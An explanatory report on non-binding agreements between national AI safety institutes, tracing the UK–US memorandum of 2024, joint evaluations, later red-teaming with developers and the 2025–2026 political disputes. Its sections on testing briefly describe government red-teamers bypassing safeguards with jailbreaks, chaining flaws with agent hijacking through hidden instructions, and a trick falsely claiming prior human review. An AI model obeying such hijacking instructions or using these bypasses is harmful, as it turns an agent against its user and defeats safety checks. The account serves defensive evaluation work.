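# Non-binding AI safety agreements between national institutes, and whether they produce sustained cooperation

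## What these agreements are and what would count as sustained cooperation

An AI safety institute is a government body that studies and tests advanced AI systems. Britain and the United States each announced one in November 2023, and other governments followed. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the American one is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). From 2024 on, governments with such institutes began to sign short agreements with each other. In a typical agreement, two institutes agree to share information, develop test methods together and run some tests jointly. The agreements create no obligation under international law and leave most of the practical details for later.

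Ministers can sign such a document within months. It is much less certain that the two institutes' staff will still be working together three or five years later, when the ministers have changed jobs and there is no summit to prepare for.

### What the institutes do, and why they want each other's help

Most of an institute's work is evaluation, meaning structured tests of what a model can do and how it fails. Staff get access to a model, sometimes before its developer releases it (a pre-deployment evaluation). They give it questions and practical tasks, such as finding a flaw in software, and score the results. In red teaming, specialists attack the model's safeguards to see whether a determined user could get dangerous help from it. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield lists the subjects these evaluations cover: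 capabilities with both civilian and military uses, effects on society, the safety and security of the system itself, and loss of human control.

The result of such a test depends a good deal on the wording of the instructions, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts it gets and the time it has. Two competent institutes can therefore test the same model for skill at cyber-attack and get different results, and until they compare procedures nobody knows whether the difference comes from the model or the method. This is the reason for joint testing exercises, in which several institutes run agreed tests on the same model and compare their methods and scores. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report whose leaders come from Beijing's AI safety institute and the University of Cambridge, puts coordinated evaluation first among five tasks for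 governments, so that the evidence becomes "comparable, interpretable and reviewable".

Institutes are also short of specialists who can judge whether a model's answer would really help someone grow a pathogen or break into a power grid, and AI companies compete for the same people. A small institute cannot cover every field, so it makes sense for one to specialise in biology and another in cyber-security, and for the two to share their expertise.

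Where developers are based also affects what an institute can do. Belfield thinks governments could concentrate on five to ten of the world's biggest companies, because so few can afford to train the most advanced models. People use those models nearly everywhere, but an institute in a country without such a company has no domestic developer to work with. It must rely on a foreign firm's goodwill or on the institute in that firm's country. Countries also share information about accidents poorly. The World Internet Conference researchers assessed 24 countries on public information up to August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. They list cross-border exchange of information about risks among the most evident gaps.

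The same geography makes the bargaining unequal. An institute with early access to the leading models has more to give than most partners can return in kind, so the partners need to offer something else, such as a good test suite, a rare specialist, or knowledge of how a model behaves in a language its developer neglected. If they can't, the better-placed institute is doing them a favour, which it will drop before other work when it is busy.

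### Treaties, memoranda, frameworks and implementing arrangements

A **treaty** is a written agreement by which states accept obligations under international law, usually after ratification, the formal approval that each state's constitution requires. In the United States, this requires the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. One example is the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, whose parties gave up nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

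A **non-binding memorandum of understanding** (MoU) is a signed statement, without legal force, of what governments or agencies intend to do together. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises the British–American memorandum of April 2024 on AI safety as a list of things the two institutes "intend to" do. Drafters choose such verbs carefully because an agreement's legal status depends more on its wording than on its title. International lawyers mostly presume that an agreement binds its signatories, whatever they call it, unless they have clearly said otherwise.

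A **framework agreement** sets aims and areas of work and leaves the operating details to later documents. It may or may not be legally binding. The United Nations climate convention of 1992 is binding. Its parties agreed to aim at stabilising greenhouse gases in the atmosphere, but the text set no binding emissions target for any country.

An **implementing arrangement** is a later document that adds the details missing from the original agreement by specifying who does what, when, with which data and under what confidentiality rules. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 did this for the climate convention by setting numerical targets for industrialised countries. The equivalent between two AI institutes would be more modest, perhaps a dozen pages naming the contact officers, the secure channel for files, the people who may see a developer's confidential data, and the procedure when one side wants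 to publish and the other does not.

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes an agreement's legal character on three scales: obligation (whether the states are legally bound), precision (whether the rules define the required conduct unambiguously) and delegation (whether a third party may interpret and apply the rules). Each can vary independently of the others. A typical memorandum between AI institutes is low on all three. But two agencies could write a very precise procedure without making it legally binding, and precision is probably more useful than legal force to the people who carry out the work.

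Details left for later may never be settled. In *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?*, the political scientist Charles Lipson (1991) points out that domestic courts can fill gaps in a contract, but an incomplete international agreement stays incomplete. He cites the international lawyer Richard Baxter, who observed that when a treaty calls for further negotiation, nobody can force the parties to agree on the missing part, or even to negotiate, and that a complaint of bad faith is "mere rhetoric". If this is true of binding treaties, it is even more true of a memorandum with no legal force.

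### Why governments choose texts that do not bind

Lipson's article, reprinted in abridged form in Simmons and Steinberg's *International Law and International Relations* (2007), is still a good account of why governments choose informal agreements. He writes that they do so to avoid a formal and visible pledge, to avoid ratification, to keep the freedom to revise the agreement, or to finish quickly.

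Non-binding agreements can be much faster to conclude than treaties. Lipson reports that the Limited Test Ban Treaty took eight years to complete and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 more than three. SALT II, the 1979 Soviet–American agreement on long-range nuclear weapons, took seven and then failed to win ratification in the Senate. Britain and the United States signed their AI memorandum five months after they announced their institutes. The comparison exaggerates the memorandum's advantage, because arms treaties are far harder to negotiate than a plan for joint research. But even if the text had taken only two years, several generations of models would have been released and replaced before the institutes received it.

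Negotiators of an informal text need not foresee every contingency, because they can revise it later. A non-binding text also suits partners who do not yet know what they want from each other. They can try an exchange, learn what it requires and what they gain from it, and then decide whether to commit further. Meanwhile, they give up less sovereignty, and governments with rather different aims can sign the same agreement.

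An older case from competition law closely resembles the AI agreements. Around 1991 the United States and the European Community considered a treaty on mergers and antitrust. According to a *Financial Times* report that Lipson cites, they dropped the idea as too complicated, partly because it would have needed approval from Congress and every member state. Instead, they discussed better information exchange, regular meetings, talks on current cases and a way to settle disputes.

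The remaining attraction of informal agreements is privacy, and it is the one that makes their results hard to judge. These agreements avoid a public ratification debate and leave the agencies that negotiated them in charge. Lipson describes agencies using them to "seal quiet bargains" with their foreign counterparts, out of sight of parts of government with other priorities.

Sometimes the parties don't need legal force. *International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer, 2010) lists simple coordination as one reason for choosing a non-binding text. If two institutes only want to record test results in the same format, neither gains by deviating once they have settled on one, so a threat of penalties would add nothing. Sharing a confidential finding about a company's model is different, because the receiving institute could leak it or never share findings in return.

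Informality also makes these agreements easy to leave and a weak signal of commitment. A partner that intends to do the work and one that mainly wants publicity can sign the same memorandum equally easily, so neither learns much about the other from the signature. Lipson observes that a promise by a lower-level agency does less to bind national policy than one by a head of government. He also sees a use in the ratification debates that informal agreements avoid, because those debates bring together the officials, legislators and private groups who later support an agreement while others carry it out. A memorandum between two institutes may have no such supporters outside the institutes themselves.

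A treaty would not necessarily solve the problem, because no international court can compel performance as a domestic court can, and the parties have to enforce every agreement themselves. Saddam Hussein declared Iraq's border treaty with Iran void although its text called the frontiers permanent and final. The United States and the Soviet Union never ratified SALT II, but they broadly kept to its limits for years, amid loud American accusations of Soviet cheating, until the United States exceeded them in late 1986.

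What a treaty changes, on Lipson's account, is the reputation at stake. He names three quantities that decide whether a state keeps its word: the immediate gain from breaking the agreement (call it *g*), the value today of the future benefits it would lose (*B*), and the expected damage to its reputation (*R*). Put as a rule, the state carries on as long as

*g* < *B* + *R*.

A treaty raises *R* because the pledge is solemn and public and a breach is easy to see. In a memorandum full of intentions, *R* is close to zero. For plain inactivity it may be exactly zero, since a government that only "intends" to share results breaks no commitment by failing to do so. The agreement then depends on *B*, so the work must be worth more to each institute than the staff time and the risk of leaks. Such agreements should therefore seldom end in formal withdrawal, which makes news and loses some goodwill,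 while neglect does neither. A failed memorandum will usually remain as a **hollow agreement**, one that still formally exists but under which little or none of the promised work is done.

A soft, or non-binding, agreement does not necessarily develop into a firmer one. Shaffer and Pollack argue in *Hard v. Soft Law* that soft and hard law often work against each other, whereas much of the literature treats them as alternatives or complements.

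### Five signs of a working agreement

**Sustained cooperation** means work that recurs without a new political push and survives changes of government, staff and priorities. An outsider can look for five signs of it.

- *Exchanges on a regular schedule.* The test is a meeting that happens because it is the first Tuesday of the month. Meetings that cluster around summits and ministerial visits show that the political push is still doing the work.
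- *Completed joint evaluations.* Announcements do not count, and one completed exercise counts for less than it seems, since institutes can staff a demonstration specially. A second and third on newer models are better evidence.
- *Staff actually exchanged.* A tester who spends half a year at the partner institute learns things that no report contains and knows afterwards whom to ring. Governments often promise to "explore" exchanges, which commits them to nothing.
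- *A working implementing arrangement.* The document must exist and people must use it. Amendments are a good indication of use, because nobody bothers to correct a procedure that lies in a drawer.
- *Survival of a change of government or a dispute.* The new ministers owe nothing to their predecessors' signatures, and a quarrel over trade or intelligence gives each side a reason to hold back.

Two invented pairs of countries, Arden with Brill and Corvia with Delmar, sign identical two-page memorandums in the same month. Three years later, their records look like this.

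| Sign | Arden and Brill | Corvia and Delmar |
|---|---|---|
| Regular exchanges | Testers hold a monthly call and a two-day meeting each spring | Delegations have met twice, each time beside an international summit |
| Joint evaluations | Four, each with a written comparison of methods | One pilot announced, no results |
| Staff exchange | Two people from each side have spent six months at the other institute | Both governments are "exploring options" |
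| Implementing arrangement | A 12-page procedure, amended after a quarrel about publication | A working group to draft one, but no draft |
| Change or dispute | Both governments lost elections and the calls went on | Corvia's new minister has never mentioned the memorandum, and neither side has withdrawn |

Most real cases will fall somewhere in between, and some signs are stronger evidence than others. The first three can all appear early, while enthusiasm is high and the officials who negotiated the text are still in their jobs. Surviving a shock is the strongest evidence, but it takes time to appear, and the earliest AI agreements date only from 2024. The implementing arrangement is a means rather than a result, though two institutes probably could not regularly exchange confidential findings without one or an equivalent under another name.

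A missed meeting or a late report should count little against an agreement. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that treaty regimes should be judged by whether overall compliance is acceptable given the interests the treaty protects, rather than by strict compliance. It adds that states often fall short without having decided to. An institute that has lost its three best biologists may be in that position. Its agreement can produce little cooperation for a year without anyone acting in bad faith, and cooperation can resume when the posts are filled.

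### What the public record cannot settle

The institutes have good reasons to keep much of what they would share secret, since a test report may contain a developer's trade secrets or a method for getting a model to help with a weapon. According to the UK government's summary of the British–American memorandum, the institutes share information only as national laws and their contracts allow. Privacy was also one of the attractions of an informal agreement, so a lack of public information does not prove that the institutes are inactive.

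A lack of published joint work is stronger evidence that an agreement is hollow if the institutes would usually publish when they were cooperating. In an invented example, an observer starts out thinking an agreement is equally likely to be active or hollow. If an active pair has a 60% chance of publishing some trace of joint work in a given year, and a hollow pair has a 5% chance, then one silent year lowers the probability that the agreement is active from 50% to about 30% (0.40 divided by 0.40 + 0.95). If the institutes are secretive, and even an active pair has only a 20% chance of publishing, the probability falls only to about 46%. Observers should therefore give more weight to silence from institutes that used to publish together every few months than to silence from a pair that never did. They can also look for indirect signs of cooperation, such as testimony to a parliament, a job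 advertisement for a liaison officer, or a test method that appears in both institutes' reports.

Even a full record of joint work would not by itself show that an agreement made a difference, because friendly institutes might have cooperated without one. Their staff know each other, often from the same companies and universities, and their governments already exchange far more sensitive material. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?*, argued that compliance with treaties is often high because states write treaties that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. Lipson similarly distinguishes cooperation from mere regularity. If each side does what suits it best whatever the other does, their behaviour may be orderly and predictable, but neither is relying on the other. Cooperation in Lipson's sense begins when each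 side changes its conduct because it expects the other to do the same, and so could end up regretting the change.

Two institutes that each publish a report and send the other a copy fall far short of cooperation. An institute that hands over its unpublished test questions is cooperating, because it accepts the risk that they will leak into a developer's training data and lose most of their value. Taking that kind of risk is better evidence of real cooperation than any number of meetings, but it doesn't show that the memorandum caused the cooperation. The memorandum may have had a mundane effect, such as giving a cautious official the authority to send a file that would otherwise have waited for a lawyer. Parties already inclined to cooperate may also be more likely to sign, and political scientists who compare hundreds of agreements try to correct for this selection statistically. There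 are only a handful of AI agreements, none more than a few years old, so there is not yet much to compare.

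## The UK–US memorandum of 2024 and the work done under it

Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, signed the memorandum on 1 April 2024. Donelan's party lost power in July 2024 and Raimondo's in January 2025. Changes of government in both countries have therefore tested the agreement, and the institutes and developers have published enough to give a fair idea of how well it worked.

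### Five intended activities

The UK government's summary lists five things that the institutes intend to do:

- develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including the methods, infrastructure and processes behind it
- perform at least one joint testing exercise on a publicly accessible model
- collaborate on technical research into AI safety
- "explore" exchanges of personnel
- share information across the breadth of their activities, "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts"

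Only the joint test comes with a number attached, which makes it the easiest of the five for an outsider to check.

The signed text seems never to have become public, although US law now requires the publication of some non-binding agreements. The British note covers only "key elements". Donelan's statement of 16 April, in UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024), repeats the note's five items almost word for word. The US Department of Commerce's press release, *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, adds that the partnership takes effect immediately.

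UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* goes further than the other official descriptions, stating that the institutes are also to share access to models and "enable expert talent transfers". Sharing access is a much bigger step than sharing results, because it lets a second government examine a company's unreleased product, and the company would presumably have to agree. Without the memorandum's full text, outsiders can't tell whether it provides for this access or the announcement was loosely worded.

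### Why developers' contracts limit what the institutes can share

Contracts probably restrict information sharing more than anything else mentioned in the summary. Neither institute owns the models it tests, and both get them through voluntary agreements with developers. In August 2024 the American institute announced such agreements with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency that houses the institute. In Britain, the government's *Memorandum of understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* leaves research on model risks to a partnership between Anthropic and UK AISI.

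A developer that hands over an unreleased model also hands over trade secrets, so it will want a say in who sees them. If its agreement with the British institute does not allow disclosure to American officials, a memorandum between the two governments cannot change that.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the US institute's agreements with the two developers are not legally binding, though the parties may well have signed separate confidentiality agreements that are. A developer hardly needs a court to enforce confidentiality, since it can stop providing models. An institute that shares a finding against a developer's wishes risks losing access to the developer's future models, and no single exchange with a partner institute is worth that loss.

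Suppose British testers find that an unreleased American model gives real help with a difficult step in growing a pathogen. The limits in the summary imply that the result would travel to their American colleagues roughly like this:

1. The developer gives UK AISI access under an agreement that covers what staff may test, keep and disclose.
2. Staff run the tests and write up the result. Their file mixes UK AISI's own material, such as its questions and scores, with the developer's secrets, such as how the safeguards work.
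3. Staff separate the two. UK AISI can decide for itself whether to give away its questions, though scores on an unreleased model may count as the developer's confidential information.
4. Lawyers check whether the agreement allows disclosure of the rest to a partner government. If it doesn't, UK AISI has to ask the developer, which may consent, offer a summary or refuse.
5. Officials check national law, above all the rules on official secrets. A finding about a biological weapon may need a security classification, and then only cleared staff can receive it, over an approved channel.
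6. The American institute receives the file with conditions on who may read it and whether other US agencies may have it. Its staff compare the result with their own, or repeat the test if they have the model.
7. If either institute wants to publish, it has to go back to its partner and the developer.

A refusal at step 4 ends the process, and outsiders would not learn of it. The process is much shorter if the American institute has its own agreement covering the same model, because it can then get the developer's confidential information directly.

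In one documented case, in June 2024, UK AISI tested a near-final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared its results with the American institute under the memorandum, according to Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*. The exchange came less than twelve weeks after the signing and about two months before the American institute announced its own agreement with Anthropic. The memorandum gave American officials results on a model they may have had no other way to examine before its release.

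The value of the results is less clear. A critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, inferred that UK AISI had only very shallow access, because Anthropic would have mentioned deeper access and because it described its techniques for getting past the model's refusals as internal. This is a guess based partly on what Anthropic did not say, but the underlying worry is sound. Testers who cannot get past a model's refusals may underestimate what it can do and pass that error to a partner institute along with their scores.

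### The joint evaluations of late 2024

By autumn both institutes could get early access to the same models. On 19 November 2024 they published their first joint evaluation, of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had released four weeks earlier. NIST's summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, covers biology, cyber-attack, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. They published a second evaluation on 18 December, thirteen days after OpenAI released o1. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* covers the same subjects except safeguards. Both developers received the findings before releasing their models.

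Much of the work used agents, meaning models that act through software tools. The model gets a task and a list of tools and proposes an action. The testing software carries out the action in an isolated computer environment and returns the output to the model, which then proposes the next action. In their technical report on the Claude test, UK AISI and the American institute, then abbreviated US AISI, describe a trial run on practice tasks (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Staff read the results and fixed prompts and environments that were holding the model back before running the full set.

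The table gives the main scores. The figures in brackets are the best scores among the older models the institutes used for comparison. All are success rates except the scores for improving machine-learning models, where 0% means no improvement and 100% means the largest improvement humans had achieved.

| Institute and tasks | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cyber-security challenges | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
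| UK: "apprentice"-level tasks from a set of 47 cyber-security challenges, 32 of them private | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| US: improving machine-learning models | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| UK: software engineering | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

The two institutes got opposite cyber-security results for both the new Claude model and o1. In the American tests, Claude did slightly worse than the best older model and o1 did clearly better, while in the British tests Claude did better and o1 did worse. Some of this is noise, since the American gap for Claude was one challenge out of 40 and NIST warns that small differences may fall within the margin of error. The tasks also differed, and the British figures cover only one level of difficulty.

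The older models' scores also changed between November and December. The upgraded Claude model scored 57% on improving machine-learning models in November, but in December, when it was one of the comparison models for o1, the best comparison score was 49%. On the British apprentice-level tasks, the best score by an older model rose from 36% to 46%. NIST does not say in its summaries why the scores changed, but the testers may have changed their set-up or run different comparison models on those tasks.

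The published biology results come only from the American institute, which used a subset of LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Without tools, the upgraded Claude model did far worse than human experts on every group of questions except those about reading tables in research papers. With bioinformatics software, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. UK AISI withheld its own biology findings for both models, and it is unclear from the reports whether American staff saw them.

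Both institutes also attacked the Claude model's safeguards with jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. The American institute used public jailbreaks, UK AISI used public and private ones, and both institutes routinely bypassed the safeguards.

The news service MLex called the testing parallel and put "joint" in quotation marks in *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024). This is mostly fair, because each institute ran its own tasks and scored them in its own way. However, US AISI and UK AISI say they worked together on methods and on interpreting the findings, and they used the same comparison models. Running the same tasks separately and then tracing any differences in the results would have better shown whether their methods agreed.

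The institutes also did more than the memorandum required. It called for one exercise on a model that was already public, which they could have done without any developer's help, but they did two on models that had not yet been released. For o1, the American institute also brought in cyber-security experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and biology experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security. Both exercises took place after Labour had replaced the Conservative government that signed the memorandum, so the work survived its first change of ministers without visible difficulty.

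### New names and a new American government

The British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, directing it towards crime and national security and away from subjects such as bias. The American institute became CAISI that June. An update in BABL AI's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Partners with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024) describes the new mission as extending beyond safety to American leadership in standards, national security and innovation.

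The subjects of the tests changed less than the institutes' names, since biology and cyber-attack, both security subjects, were already central in 2024. In some ways the two renamed institutes fit together better than before, because both now justify their work by national security. The larger change was in whom CAISI served. The Commerce Department made it the industry's main point of contact within the US government, and the White House's AI Action Plan gave it the task of working with American developers to protect the private sector from security risks. These instructions do not rule out work with Britain, but CAISI has to justify to its own political leaders the time it spends on a foreign partner.

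The institutes do not seem to have published a third joint report in the same form as the two from 2024. Later accounts instead describe each institute working with the developers over a longer period and repeatedly testing their defences.

### Joint and parallel work in 2025 and 2026

On 12 September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with the two institutes. With OpenAI, the institutes had separate jobs. CAISI looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which browses websites and operates software for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two flaws that seemed useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. It then combined them with agent hijacking, an attack in which hidden instructions take over the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time. It would have let an attacker control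 the computer systems that the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025 through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave it versions of the models without some of their safeguards, unpublished prototypes, internal policy guidance and access to the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI changed its defences, which UK AISI then tested again. This access was deeper than either institute had described in 2024. The work was sustained cooperation by most standards, but it was between an institute and a company rather than between two institutes.

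Anthropic's case is harder to classify. Both institutes tested its Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block jailbreaks, on models that included Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes this work as done under their "respective agreements" with the company. The findings included a simple trick, falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material, and a universal jailbreak serious enough for Anthropic to redesign the system's architecture. But Anthropic credits the findings to "government red-teamers" without separating American from British work, so it is unclear how much, if anything, the two teams shared.

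The institutes themselves described this as more of a partnership. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) states that CAISI's research and evaluations were "completed in partnership with the UK AI Security Institute". In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, UK AISI calls the collaboration with CAISI successful and says it looks forward to more.

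The companies' accounts deserve more weight on who did what, because they describe particular tasks and the institutes' statements do not. According to OpenAI, the two institutes worked in parallel. According to Anthropic, they had the same target and perhaps did some of the work together. Even parallel work saves scarce specialists' time, and once both institutes have agreements with a developer, it is much easier to get permission for them to talk to each other. But neither account describes any such exchange, for example one team passing a method to the other or a British result changing an American test.

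There is less public evidence of work under the memorandum in 2026. On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit its new instructions, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* identifies those earlier partnerships as the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that remained unreleased. Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none.

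When the American institute announced its first agreements in August 2024, it planned to give the companies feedback "in close collaboration with its partners at the U.K. AI Safety Institute". The announcement of May 2026 does not mention Britain. Evaluators from across the US government may take part, and they give feedback through a task force of American agencies. The omission may mean little, since press releases leave out plenty, and the terms of the agreements may matter more. If the renegotiated agreements do not provide for sharing with an ally, the contracts now limit sharing more tightly, without any change to the memorandum. The new agreements also allow testing in classified environments, and results from those tests can reach British staff only through the channels for classified information. Britain and America have such channels, but using them gives another set of officials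 the power to refuse.

In March 2026 CAISI began working with OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping the data confidential (Edwards 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). If these methods work well enough, a developer might eventually let a second institute check a result without revealing confidential details of the model.

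Both institutes were still testing models in mid-2026. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists UK AISI and CAISI as separate outside evaluators of its models, so each worked with at least one leading American company. Britain's relationship, however, depended on the goodwill of foreign firms and their government. This became clear in September 2026, when a White House request led to a dispute over British access to American models.

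### The Tech Prosperity Deal and its suspension

On 18 September 2025, during President Trump's state visit, the two governments signed a second agreement covering the institutes, the Technology Prosperity Deal. It is a non-binding memorandum on AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology, and this time the full text is public, as the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*. Its one item on the institutes calls for them to advance their partnership towards "a shared mission to promote secure AI innovation" by working on best practices in measurement and standards, improving their understanding of the most advanced models, and exchanging talent.

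The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) says that the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership. "Refocuses" is the more informative verb, since the item on the partnership omits joint testing and information sharing between the institutes, two of the 2024 activities. It does include staff exchange, but still as a future activity, seventeen months after the 2024 memorandum promised to explore it. The deal did not replace that memorandum, because it leaves existing agreements between the two governments unaffected. A week after the signing, CAISI described its continuing work with UK AISI in nearly the same words as the deal, so its statement is weak evidence of any particular project.

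The deal's procedures are more specific than those in the published summary of 2024. It calls for a working group of ministers within six months and a formal review of progress every year. Either side can leave by written notice, which takes effect after 180 days by default. But the deal becomes operative only "alongside substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal, a trade agreement that the two governments had reached in May 2025. At least on paper, this made cooperation between AI testers depend on negotiations about food rules and steel.

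In December 2025 the United States used the condition. TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, announced that Britain must make "substantial progress" in the trade talks before the tech deal could resume. ITPro's *UK's 'Tech Prosperity Deal' with US hits rocky ground* reports that he cited the section of the deal containing the condition. The American complaints concerned British rules on food and industrial goods, and reportedly also the Online Safety Act, which requires technology companies to protect users from harmful content. None concerned how either institute tests models. Washington never had to give formal notice of withdrawal, because the terms allowed it to argue that the deal was not yet operative.

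British ministers avoided the word "suspended". Asked in January 2026 whether the deal had been suspended, the junior technology minister Kanishka Narayan replied that the government looked forward to "resuming work", according to *Trade Agreements* (2026), the Parallel Parliament website's copy of the parliamentary record. In February the *Financial Times* reported a tentative restart on civil nuclear power and fusion, according to CNA's *US-UK tech deal cautiously restarts with focus on nuclear projects, FT reports*, which notes that Reuters could not verify the report. The newspaper also reported that the AI and quantum parts were not progressing, according to *СМИ* (2026), an article by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti.

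In answer to a question about the ministerial working group on 22 April, Narayan was still referring to discussions about "future governance and delivery timelines", according to Parallel Parliament. The group would have been due a month earlier if the deal had taken effect when it was signed. An MP asked about the group again in May.

By late October the revival was still "partial", according to *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026). Talks had stalled over Britain's tax on digital services and its online safety rules, and the United States was threatening 100% tariffs on countries that introduce digital taxes.

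There is no sign that the suspension stopped the two institutes from talking. They had worked together before the deal existed, and their 2024 memorandum has no known link to trade. But the suspension removed the newest political backing for staff exchanges, and ministers had no working group in which they might have followed up on the institutes' progress.

### The five activities so far

The ratings below are based on public evidence up to August 2026. They cover joint work by the two institutes and leave out the larger exercises that several countries ran together.

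| Activity in the 2024 summary | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shared approach to evaluations | Partly done | The institutes compared methods and used common comparison models in 2024, but kept separate tasks and scoring |
| At least one joint test on a publicly accessible model | Done | Two in 2024, both on models before release, which is harder than what the summary asked for |
| Technical research | Partly done | Both institutes called the 2025 work on safeguards a collaboration, but OpenAI described separate tasks |
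| Explore personnel exchanges | No public evidence | The September 2025 deal still lists exchanges as an aim |
| Share information | Partly done | Anthropic documented one transfer in June 2024, and the institutes worked together on interpreting the late-2024 results, but nothing public shows a regular flow |

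## The 2026 dispute over British access to American models

A security dispute in September 2026 left it unclear for about six weeks whether UK AISI could still examine the strongest American models before their release. The trade dispute that stalled the Technology Prosperity Deal does not seem to have affected testing.

### Mythos 5.1 and the director's letter

On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards and particular strengths in biology and cyber-security. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the company's announcement that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". Anthropic added that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad.

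UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 for pre-release testing. The *Financial Times* reported the exclusion about a week later, and it was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of such testing, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that, as recently as 16 June, a minister had told the House of Lords that UK AISI was one of a few organisations with early access to Mythos and its sister model Fable.

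British officials had reason to worry about losing access before September. On 12 June the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. In August the *Financial Times* reported that Britain's Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest models, according to Minval Politika's Russian-language article *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*.

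UK AISI was also under pressure from Parliament. Byrne (2026), the chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter of 7 September, that a July request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. His letter does not mention Mythos, but the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to the committee that month that UK AISI had not had Mythos 5.1. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had it. He added that UK AISI still had pre-release access to some of the world's most capable models, and that it had tested OpenAI's new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, before its release.

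### The White House request

On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which handles cyber-security policy in the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. According to CNA, Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. The next day a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, in a story carried by Business Standard. The stated aim was to ensure American systems were secure before partners received the models.

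Mint quotes the senior American official as saying this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". The claim is hard to check because the White House has not published its rules for reviewing models. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported in August that the administration would not disclose them, including which models they cover and which "trusted partners" get early access. Bloomberg described the request as a change of policy. In June, the same office and the White House's science office had already asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. A general policy of this kind was therefore probably no more than a few months old.

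UK AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra is consistent with the official's claim, because American testers may have seen the model first and raised no objection. In that case, the policy made the British wait but did not exclude them. This account fits Mythos 5.1 less well, because Anthropic had already given that model to American organisations, so the US review was presumably over. A likelier explanation is that the White House wanted those organisations to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before anyone abroad had the model, but no official has said this about Mythos 5.1 on the record.

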